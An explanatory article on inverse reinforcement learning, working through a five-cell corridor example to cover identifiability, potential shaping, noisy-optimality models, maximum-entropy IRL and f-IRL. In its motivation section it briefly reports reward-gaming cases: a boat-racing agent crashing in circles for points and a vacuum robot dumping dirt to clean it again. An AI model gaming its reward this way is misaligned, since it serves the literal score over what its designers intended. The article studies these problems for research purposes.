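# Learning reward functions from observed state transitions

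## What a reward function is and what a record of transitions contains

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the reward function is the rule that sets this number. In chess the rule is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. Driving and cooking have no such obvious rule, and when people write one anyway, the agent often scores well but does the wrong thing. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer instead assumes that someone who already does the task is pursuing some reward, and infers the reward function from their behaviour.

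The observer has a record of which states followed which, without the rewards. How much of the reward function the observer can recover depends on what the record contains, and at least as much on what the observer assumes about the person or machine that produced it.

### States, actions and return

Nearly all work on the problem describes the environment as a Markov decision process. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a, s′), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics T(s′ | s, a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Some papers let the reward depend on the state alone, or on the state and the action. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A transition is one step of the process and contains a state, the action if someone recorded it, and the next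 state.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and then goes back to its policy. For an agent that acts optimally the two satisfy

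Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over s′, with V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a).

This is Bellman's equation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the machine-learning work and a parallel literature in economics, explains that the equation is so useful because, when γ is below 1, it has exactly one solution, and applying the equation repeatedly to any initial guess for V leads to that solution.

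A small example will do for most of what follows. A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent can go left or right, one cell at a time, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that it begins in cell 4 and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The observed agent walks right until it reaches cell 4 and then stays there by pressing against the wall. Starting from cell 0, it spends four steps without reward and then collects 1 at every step, so its return is 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9⁴/0.1 = 6.561. Bellman's equation gives the rest:

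| Cell | V | Q of going right | Q of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.561 | 6.561 | 5.905 |
| 1 | 7.290 | 7.290 | 5.905 |
| 2 | 8.100 | 8.100 | 6.561 |
| 3 | 9.000 | 9.000 | 7.290 |
| 4 | 10.000 | 10.000 | 9.100 |

Going right has the higher Q in every cell, so the observed agent is optimal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward and the machine computes the last two columns. In the inverse problem, the observer sees an agent walking right and has to infer the reward.

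### Why anyone would want to run the problem backwards

Hand-written rewards can fail because the agent optimises exactly what the programmer wrote, even when the programmer wanted something else. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent trained on the score never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it run up points by crashing round in circles. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, which does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

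Other reward functions are hard to write at all. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that even putting a peg into a hole requires a far from trivial reward function when the robot sees only camera images. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of a driver, who weighs speed against distance to the next car and against the nuisance of changing lanes, but cannot state how much weight each gets.

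Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body. Two years later, Ng and Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the algorithms need the complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to any real case.

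Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for learning a reward function. One was scientific. If reinforcement learning is a fair model of how people and animals learn, the reward they act on is an unknown quantity worth measuring. The other was to build agents that do a task well. A reward function is often a much shorter description of a task than a policy is, and it can remain useful after changes that make a copied policy fail. For example, if someone swaps the two controls in the corridor, an agent that copies the old button presses ends up in cell 0, while an agent that plans again for the same reward still ends up in cell 4.

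*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that how accurate a learned reward (the reward function that the method infers) must be depends on its use. It can differ from the true reward (the one the observed agent acts on) if the goal is only to reproduce the behaviour and it helps with imitation, but not if the goal is to know what a person prefers. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is mostly an engineering one. Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent.

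### Five kinds of record

Methods differ in what they get to see, and results from one kind of record do not carry over to another without argument. The corridor walk looks like this in each of them:

| Record | What it holds | The corridor walk in that form |
|---|---|---|
| State-action-state triples | each state, the action, the next state | (0, right, 1), (1, right, 2), … (4, right, 4) |
| State pairs | each state and the next | (0, 1), (1, 2), … (4, 4) |
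| Video | one image per moment | frames of a figure moving along a corridor |
| A single state | one state and no sequence | the agent is in cell 4 |
| A partner's replies | a person's actions in answer to a machine's | the machine steps left, the person points right |

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses "demonstrations" only for records that include actions, and "observations" for records of states alone. State pairs and video are both observations in this sense.

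In the corridor, leaving out the actions loses no information. The dynamics are known and deterministic, and a move from cell 2 to cell 3 can only have come from "right", so an observer can fill in the missing column. With a third action, "wait", the observer could no longer do this in cell 4, where waiting and pressing against the wall look the same. The actions may also be unrecoverable if the dynamics are random, and they may have no meaning for the learner if the demonstrator has a human arm and the learner has a gripper.

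Video also leaves out the state. The learner gets only pixels and has to work out which differences between frames matter to the task. Much of the work on video does not try to explain the demonstrator's behaviour. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) distinguishes IRL, which explains behaviour through a reward, from progress models, which score how far a task has got directly from the images. Such a score can be used to assess a robot that does the task quite differently from the person in the video.

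A single state can provide some evidence about the reward function if the observer knows that the agent has been acting for a while. The purposeful agent is certain to be in cell 4 after four steps. An agent that wanders at random spends a fifth of its time in each cell in the long run. A single late observation in cell 4 is therefore five times as probable for the purposeful agent as for the wandering one.

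The last kind of record comes from assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. The person can act to inform the machine about the reward, whereas a driver filmed from a bridge has no reason to inform anyone.

### Why transitions alone leave the reward open

Suppose the record is as good as it could be, with every state and every action. For a trajectory τ, Gleave and Toyer write its probability as a product:

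p(τ) = I(s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) π(a₁ | s₁) × …

Here I(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. The reward function does not appear in the product. The environment's dynamics are the same whatever the agent wants, so the reward can affect the record only through π, and only if the agent's choices depend on it. When Gleave and Toyer fit a reward by maximum likelihood, the starting-state and dynamics terms are the same for every candidate reward, so they do not affect the comparison.

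If an agent walks the corridor by tossing a fair coin at every step, each choice has probability ½ under any reward function. An observer of a million such steps will learn where "left" and "right" lead from all five cells, but nothing about the reward. The purposeful agent's record does provide information about the reward, but that agent never goes left, so an observer who did not already know the dynamics would learn only half of them.

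When the data contain only states, the probability of moving from s to s′ is Σ π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a), summed over the unobserved actions, and it no longer separates into a policy factor and a dynamics factor. If the corridor had a wind so strong that both actions carried the agent right, the coin-tosser would leave the same state pairs as the agent that wants to be in cell 4. An observer would have to know about the wind to tell whether it or the agent's choices caused the movement.

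Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difficulty remains even when the observer has perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the agent's policy. They split the agent into a reward function and a planner, which is any process that turns a reward function into a policy. Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The short proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. In the corridor, the agent that walks right may be maximising a reward of 1 in cell 4, minimising a reward of −1 there, or walking right out of habit, in which case it could have any reward function.

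The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this fails here. Negating both a planner and its reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so the perverse agent is about as simple as the sensible one. The habit-driven agent is likely to be simpler than both, at least when the agent is a human whose real mixture of reason and bias takes a long description. This argument is less secure than the first theorem, because description length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language without a settled definition of the term. Nobody who works on IRL tries to do without an assumption about the planner anyway, so the practical questions are which assumption to make and how much harm it does when it is wrong.

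### Exact and noisy optimality

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent is exactly optimal, meaning that it takes only actions with the highest Q in the current state. Each recorded action then gives an inequality that the reward must satisfy. The observed agent in the corridor gives five, Q(s, right) ≥ Q(s, left) for each cell s. The true reward satisfies them, but so does a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. Any reward made from the true one by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, also satisfies them.

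Assuming exact optimality also makes the inference sensitive to a single mistake. If the agent steps left from cell 2 even once, through a slip or distraction, the true reward violates an inequality and the observer must permanently discard that reward.

The second assumption allows for slips by making better actions more probable without making them certain:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ), summed over all actions b.

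The number σ sets the amount of noise. As σ shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes exactly optimal, and as σ grows, the agent behaves more like the coin-tosser. With the Q-values from the table and σ = 1, the agent goes right with probability 0.66 in cell 0, 0.80 in cell 1, 0.82 in cell 2, 0.85 in cell 3 and 0.71 in cell 4. It is least reliable in cell 0, where a mistake loses the least reward because a step left only wastes one move. The step left from cell 2, which ruled out the true reward under exact optimality, now has probability 0.18 and is only mild evidence against that reward. With σ = 0.1, the agent errs less than once in 700 steps even in cell 0.

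Two versions of this formula are in use, and they differ in which Q goes into it. In the version that the literature calls Boltzmann-rational, Q is the ordinary one from Bellman's equation. It is the return of an agent that will make no more mistakes after this step, which is an odd thing to assume of an agent that makes them all the time. The maximum causal entropy version repairs this. It supposes that the agent maximises its return plus a bonus of σ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. The policy that solves this problem has the exponential form above, with a "soft" Q in which the maximum in Bellman's equation gives way to a smoothed one:

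V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), summed over the actions a.

Gleave and Toyer value the entropy bonus because it gives every action some probability, so no set of human demonstrations, however clumsy, is impossible under the model. Economists reached the same equations from a different assumption. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent always chooses optimally, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see, such as a passing mood, so its behaviour looks random only from outside. If these hidden factors follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match the maximum-entropy ones exactly. A good fit to the data therefore cannot show whether a person's odd choices were errors or had reasons behind them.

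The coin-tosser shows how much the inferred reward depends on the assumption. Under either noisy model, equal probabilities for left and right mean equal Q-values, and if the reward depends only on the cell, equal Q-values throughout the corridor mean the reward is the same in all five cells. The observer would conclude that the agent has no preference about where it is. That may be right, but if the agent badly wants to reach cell 4 and cannot plan, the conclusion is wrong and a longer record would not correct it.

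People depart from optimality in ways that do not average out. Skalse and Abate list two that the standard models leave out. People discount the future hyperbolically, so they prefer a larger, later reward when both rewards are far off but switch to the smaller one as it comes near. They are also often sensitive to risk, whereas the models assume they are indifferent to it. An observer who treats a repeated bias as random noise will attribute to the person a preference they do not have. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a companion paper by Skalse and Abate, analyses exact optimality and both noisy models, and finds that a very mild error in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can produce a very large error in the learned reward.

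## Which rewards the same behaviour cannot tell apart

Even if the observer has the right model of the agent, knows the dynamics and has a record of unlimited length, many reward functions fit that record. Some differ from the true reward only in their units. Others would make a newly trained agent behave differently than the true reward would once the environment changed. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data would single out the true reward, and which differences it would leave unresolved.

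### Constants and units

Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, fits the walk to cell 4. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward makes every policy optimal in every environment, so no further experiments on the same agent could rule it out.

A reward that does vary can change in two ways without affecting the optimal policy. Adding a constant c to every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, and multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number. Amin and Singh compare the choice among these equivalent rewards to one between dollars and cents, and settle it by rescaling each reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). The result for adding a constant requires a process that never ends. If reaching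 cell 4 ended the walk, an extra 1 per step would favour policies that never reach it.

If the agent is noisy, a constant reward predicts that it goes left and right equally often, so a steady lean to the right rules that reward out. The reward's scale now affects behaviour too. With σ = 1, doubling the reward raises the probability of going right in cell 0 from 0.66 to 0.79. But doubling σ as well restores the original probabilities, so an observer who does not know σ cannot tell whether the agent has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a weaker one and chooses carefully.

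### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is more troublesome, because it changes how rewards compare from one place to another. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Along a trajectory, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Over n steps, the discounted potentials cancel except for the first and last, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, so the return from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. All policies therefore keep their ranking, and the optimal policy stays optimal. The argument doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it holds in every environment. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999.

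In the corridor, let Φ(s) = s, so each cell's potential is its number. A step right from cell 0 now earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and pressing against the wall in cell 4 earns 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 4 = 0.6.

| Cell | True reward, either action | Shaped reward, right | Shaped reward, left | V under the shaped reward | Q of right minus Q of left, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 6.561 | 0.656 |
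| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 6.290 | 1.385 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | −1.1 | 6.100 | 1.539 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 6.000 | 1.710 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 6.000 | 0.900 |

The shaped reward is a poor description of what the agent wants. The largest reward is for leaving cell 0, and staying in cell 4 earns no more than the step that leads there. Yet an agent that plans for this reward walks to cell 4 and stays. The last column shows that a noisy agent would make the same mistakes equally often with or without shaping, because shaping lowers both Q-values in a cell by the same amount and the choice probabilities depend only on their difference.

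The proof works only if the reward depends on the next state. Many methods instead learn a reward r(s, a), which can only contain the average of γΦ(s′) under the old dynamics. Rawat and Rust note that the guarantee then fails in a new environment. If someone swaps the corridor's controls, a learned reward that gave 0.9 for pressing the "right" button in cell 0 still gives 0.9, although the button no longer moves the agent.

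### Next states and unvisited states

When the dynamics are random, the observer also cannot tell which outcome of an action the reward favours. Suppose a step right from cell 3 fails one time in five and leaves the agent where it was. A reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure averages 0.8 per attempt, and so does a reward of 0 for each success and 4 for each failure. The agent chooses an action before it knows the outcome, so only the average enters Q, and both rewards produce the same behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) therefore replaces the reward with its average over next states, which does not change behaviour as long as the dynamics stay fixed. Skalse and Abate keep the next state in the reward because the averaged form hides this part of the ambiguity.

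Observed behaviour constrains the reward even less in states that the agent never visits. An optimal agent that starts in cell 2 never enters cells 0 and 1. If cell 0 earned x per step and the other cells earned their true rewards, the agent would turn back only if x were above 1. Its walk to the right is therefore compatible with any x up to 1, including −1,000. Similarly, film of good drivers shows that they prefer the road to the ditch, but not by how much.

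A noisy agent eventually visits every state it can reach, which only partly solves this problem. Cao and colleagues point out that a state that can't be reached from the starting point provides no information about its reward under any policy. In a real record, the same is true of a reachable state that the agent has not yet visited.

### The feasible reward set

All the rewards under which the observed policy is optimal make up the feasible reward set. For an exactly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, Ng and Russell wrote this set as a list of linear inequalities, which Amin and Singh restate with one line per action a:

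(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the state values under the policy, so the inequality requires that the policy's action leads, on average, to next states worth at least as much as those a leads to. Together with a lower and an upper bound on each reward, the inequalities enclose a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid with one dimension per state, so any average of two reward functions in the set is also in the set. Observing the agent in more environments adds inequalities and shrinks the polytope.

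The set can be very large. In the corridor, suppose the observer knows that cells 0, 1 and 2 earn 0 and cell 4 earns 1, but doesn't know the reward of cell 3. If it were above 1, the agent would do better to stay near cell 3 than to settle in cell 4. If it were below −9, the penalty for crossing cell 3 would outweigh the value of reaching cell 4 one step later, which is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Every value from −9 to 1 fits the observed walk. An algorithm that returns one reward from this range must use an additional rule to choose it, such as preferring small numbers or a wide margin between the best policy and the next best.

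### How much more a noisy agent reveals

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more, provided that it makes them in the way the observer assumes. Under the maximum causal entropy model, σ log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), with the soft versions of both. Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′.

Cao and colleagues prove that any function of the state can be used as V. Each choice determines exactly one reward, for which the observed policy is optimal and the chosen function is the soft value function. Adding γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) to both sides gives the Q-values, σ log π(a | s) + V(s). Their smoothed maximum over the actions is V(s), because the probabilities sum to 1. V therefore solves the soft Bellman equation, and since that equation has only one solution, V is the soft value function.

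Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one value of V per state. In the corridor, the observer has to work out ten rewards from five probabilities. Two choices of V give rewards that differ by potential shaping, averaged over next states, so shaping is the only ambiguity under this model.

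Setting V to zero everywhere gives r = σ log π(a | s), which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. It fits the record perfectly but only restates the policy. For the noisy agent in the corridor, with σ = 1, the reward for going right would be −0.42 in cell 0, −0.17 in cell 3 and −0.34 in cell 4. An agent with this reward is myopic, since every state has the same value and it has nothing to plan for. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume a myopic demonstrator.

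To determine V, the observer has to know something about the reward beforehand. Economists often assume a value for the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, in which a reader can always stop, and Lee and colleagues assume that stopping earns 0. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor fits the observed choices just as well as the right one, but gives wrong predictions about what people would do in new circumstances.

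Another option is to assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Cao and colleagues first give a test of whether any such reward fits the policy. In the corridor, some V has to satisfy

σ log [π(right | s) / π(left | s)] = γ[V(cell to the right) − V(cell to the left)]

in all five cells, with a wall sending the agent back to the cell it is in. If some V does, the next question is whether it is the only one, apart from a constant. Call two states linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, and link further states through chains of such pairs. When the dynamics are deterministic, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the chains connect all the states. With random dynamics the same condition works if each state offers enough different actions: as many with linearly independent outcome probabilities as there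 are possible next states.

The corridor passes the test, because cell 0 links 0 with 1, cell 1 links 0 with 2, cell 2 links 1 with 3, and cell 3 links 2 with 4, which connects every cell. So once the observer knows the rewards of the other cells, the reward of cell 3 has a single possible value here, whereas the optimal walk allowed anything between −9 and 1. A ring of six cells in which the agent has to move at every step fails the test. The agent can only go from even cells to odd ones and from odd cells to even ones, so no chain connects the two groups. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every even cell and subtracting 1 from the reward of every odd cell leaves the behaviour unchanged, because each bonus cancels the discounted penalty that follows it.

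All this depends on the entropy bonus. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows this by replacing the bonus with other terms. Its smallest example has one state and two actions, which earn 0 and 2. With the entropy bonus, the agent takes every action with some probability. It takes the better action with probability 0.88, and the observer can recover the difference of 2 as the logarithm of 0.88/0.12. With a penalty on the squared probabilities instead, the agent never takes the worse action. The observer can then conclude only that the better action earns at least 1 more, because lowering the reward of an action the agent never takes would not change its behaviour.

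### What goes missing with the actions

Cao and colleagues estimate the policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the dynamics by counting where each action leads. Both counts need recorded actions, but pairs of successive states show only the combined effect of the policy and the dynamics.

If the observer already knows the dynamics, how much ambiguity not seeing the actions adds depends on how distinct the actions' effects are. For example, the corridor could have a third action, "stumble", which moves the agent left or right with equal probability. An agent that leaves cell 2 equally often in each direction may be choosing evenly between left and right, or it may be stumbling every time because stumbling takes less effort. Both agents produce the same state pairs but have different rewards. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state reduces this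 ambiguity, because effort then cannot be a motive, and actions with identical effects must have the same Q-value and so the same probability.

If the observer does not know the dynamics either, state pairs alone cannot rule out any reward that depends on the state. Any record of state pairs could come from an agent with no influence on where it goes, like the one in the strong wind, and every such reward would fit that agent's behaviour. To learn anything about the reward from video or state pairs, a method needs information about what else the agent could have done, whether from a simulator, the learner's own experiments or an assumption.

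### Whether preferences and mistakes come apart

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. The observed policy then rules out no reward, because for every reward, some planner (a way of turning rewards into behaviour) would produce that policy. A machine trying to serve the agent could not hedge against this uncertainty either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) which implies that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward under which its regret (the reward it loses by not acting optimally) is at least half the largest possible regret.

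Their claim that a preference for simple explanations does not help has two halves, and the first is close to a proof. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Applying a planner to a reward is a short operation, so no planner-reward pair can be much shorter than the policy it yields. They then build three pairs directly from the policy:

- a planner that ignores the reward and returns the policy, with a reward of zero;
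- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- the reverse of the second pair, a planner that seeks the lowest immediate reward, with that reward negated.

Each pair takes only slightly more code than the policy, so all three are among the shortest pairs, but none is a useful account of what the person wants.

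The second half of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the pair people would accept as reasonable is not among the shortest. They give three reasons. First, a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the planner would have to include that difference too. Second, people disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in an experiment on rational choice changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. Third, nobody has found a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

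These reasons show that the reasonable pair is long, but the argument requires it to be longer than the policy, and human behaviour is complicated too. If the brain does contain something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for the behaviour may work by running them. The three empty pairs, which are built from the policy, would then be slightly longer than the true pair. However, the true pair also determines where the behaviour is mistaken, which must make the program longer unless there is some short way of computing the mistakes from the behaviour. Nobody knows of one, but that is weak evidence that none exists, and the conjecture remains open.

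The reply does not rule out the negated pair, which is only slightly longer than the true pair, however long the true pair is. A strict preference for the shortest program would still choose correctly, but narrowly. If the negation adds three bits, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the true pair, which is weak assurance for a machine about to act on the answer. More data would not improve the odds, because both pairs predict the same actions. Any theory in physics can be altered in a similar way, but this causes no concern because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the Occam's razor paper, explains, theories that make identical predictions are equally good for predicting. The point of working out what people want, however, is to satisfy it, as *preferences as an instinctive stance* argues, and for that purpose a reward and its negative are opposites.

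Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Ruling out their three pairs by hand takes very little information, but other pairs nearly as empty would replace them. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. The noisy-optimality models are also normative assumptions, and are strong enough to yield a definite reward.

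### A wrong model of the demonstrator

These assumptions are also false of people, and a reward can be uniquely determined but wrong. The corridor shows that even a slight error in the assumptions can cause this. Suppose the agent is Boltzmann-rational with σ = 1, but the observer models it as a maximum causal entropy agent with the same σ and a reward that depends only on the cell. The two models differ only in whether the agent allows for its own future mistakes. The test for a state-only reward succeeds, the fit is perfect, and the reward is unique up to a constant. With cell 0 set to 0, the learned rewards are 0, 0.19, 0.22, 0.25 and 1.08, while the true ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. An agent that plans for the learned reward still goes to cell 4. If that cell were blocked, however, it would wait in cell 3, while the real agent would have no preference among the remaining cells.

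Mistakes about what the demonstrator was free to do have a similar effect. In another of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, the two actions again earn 0 and 2, but a rule lets the agent take the better one at most three quarters of the time. The agent takes it exactly that often, and an observer who does not know about the rule infers a reward difference of 1.10. An observer who knows about the rule can infer only that the difference is at least 1.10, because any such difference would lead to the same behaviour under the rule. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that some errors about the available choices are catastrophic for the inferred reward.

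One response is to build better models of people. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Another response is to learn the model of the demonstrator from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this, learning the model and the reward in separate steps, and ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate do not expect either approach to produce a model free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so they set out to find exactly which departures from each standard model the inference tolerates. Because even a mild error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, a model that predicts behaviour well may still lead to wrong conclusions about what the demonstrator wants.

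## Learning a reward by matching the states a demonstrator visits

Most practical methods adopt the noisy-optimality model despite its flaws. They train a learner on a first guess at the reward, compare the states it visits with those the demonstrator visited, and adjust the guess until the two agree. The learner's attempts provide evidence of what else the demonstrator could have done, which is missing from a record of the demonstrator's states.

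### Maximum-entropy IRL

Brian Ziebart and colleagues published the best-known version in 2008. Take trajectories of T steps, without discounting, and let r(τ) be the total reward of the states that trajectory τ enters. The model gives τ the probability

w(τ) exp(r(τ)/σ) / Z,

where w(τ) is the part that the environment contributes, σ is the noise level, and Z is the sum of w(τ) exp(r(τ)/σ) over all trajectories. The method looks for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The logarithm of the probability is

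log w(τ) + r(τ)/σ − log Z.

Suppose the reward of one state s rises slightly. The first term stays the same, because the dynamics do not depend on the reward. The second grows at the rate n(s)/σ, where n(s) counts how often τ enters s. Log Z grows at the rate

(1/Z) Σ w(τ) exp(r(τ)/σ) n(s)/σ, summed over all trajectories,

which is the average number of visits to s by an agent that follows the model, divided by σ. Averaging over the record gives the gradient:

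(1/σ) × (demonstrator's average visits to s − learner's average visits to s).

The method therefore raises the reward in states the demonstrator visits more often than the learner, and lowers it in states the learner visits more often. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) derives the same gradient for rewards that also depend on the action. For these rewards, the method compares how often the demonstrator and the learner take each action in each state, so the record of the demonstrator's behavior must include actions. A record of states is enough if the reward depends only on the state.

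Suppose the demonstrator starts in cell 2 of the corridor and takes two steps, entering cells 3 and 4. The learner starts in the same cell with a reward of zero everywhere, so it moves left or right with equal probability. It enters cells 3 and 4, 3 and 2, 1 and 2, or 1 and 0, each with probability ¼. The demonstrator enters cell 4 once and the learner enters it 0.25 times on average, so with σ = 1 the gradient for cell 4 is 0.75. The gradient is 0.5 for cell 3, −0.5 for cells 1 and 2, and −0.25 for cell 0. The learner then trains on the new reward and goes right more often, which shrinks the differences between its average visit counts and the demonstrator's.

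The updates never quite reach zero here, because this demonstrator makes no mistakes and a noisy learner always makes some. Without a limit, they would increase the rewards forever. Programmers therefore cap the reward or stop early, so the scale of the learned reward depends partly on where they stop.

The trajectory formula also has a flaw when the dynamics are random. It makes chance outcomes more probable if they earn more reward, although the agent cannot control them. The maximum causal entropy model corrects this and leads to the same comparison of visits. The two models agree in deterministic environments such as the corridor.

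Ziebart's method predicted the behaviour of taxi drivers using a reward that was a weighted sum of features. Later work replaced the sum with neural networks. The main computational burden is solving a reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward.

### f-IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL maximises the probability of whole trajectories. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, instead minimise the distance between two state distributions, ρ_E for the demonstrator and ρ for the learner. For each state, let u = ρ_E(s)/ρ(s), so that u is above 1 where the learner goes too seldom. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the learner's states, for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. The choice f(u) = u log u gives the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and other choices give the reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences. The algorithm repeats three steps:

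1. Train a maximum-entropy policy on the current reward and collect its trajectories.
2. Train a classifier to tell the demonstrator's states from the learner's. The best possible classifier outputs D(s) = ρ_E(s)/(ρ_E(s) + ρ(s)), so D/(1 − D) is an estimate of u.
3. Move the parameters of the reward a small distance against the gradient of the divergence, which is

(1/σT) cov(Σ h(u(sₜ)), Σ ∇r(sₜ)), with h(u) = f(u) − u f′(u).

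Both sums run over the states of one trajectory, and the covariance is taken across the learner's trajectories. The formula comes from multiplying two rates of change and adding up the products over all states. Raising the reward of a state s* makes the trajectories through s* more probable, which changes the learner's share of time in each state s at the rate cov(n(s), n(s*))/(σT). Changing that share changes the divergence at the rate h(u(s)).

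For the forward KL divergence, h(u) = −u. A state's reward then rises if the trajectories through it have a higher total of u than the average trajectory. For the coin-tossing learner in the corridor, the four trajectories have totals of 6, 2, 0 and 0, and the first updates are:

| Cell | Demonstrator's visits | Learner's visits | u | Classifier output | Maximum-entropy update | f-IRL update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
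| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.80 | +0.75 | +0.50 |

Both methods change the rewards in the same direction. Cell 2's reward falls less under f-IRL because one of the two trajectories that return to that cell also passes through cell 3.

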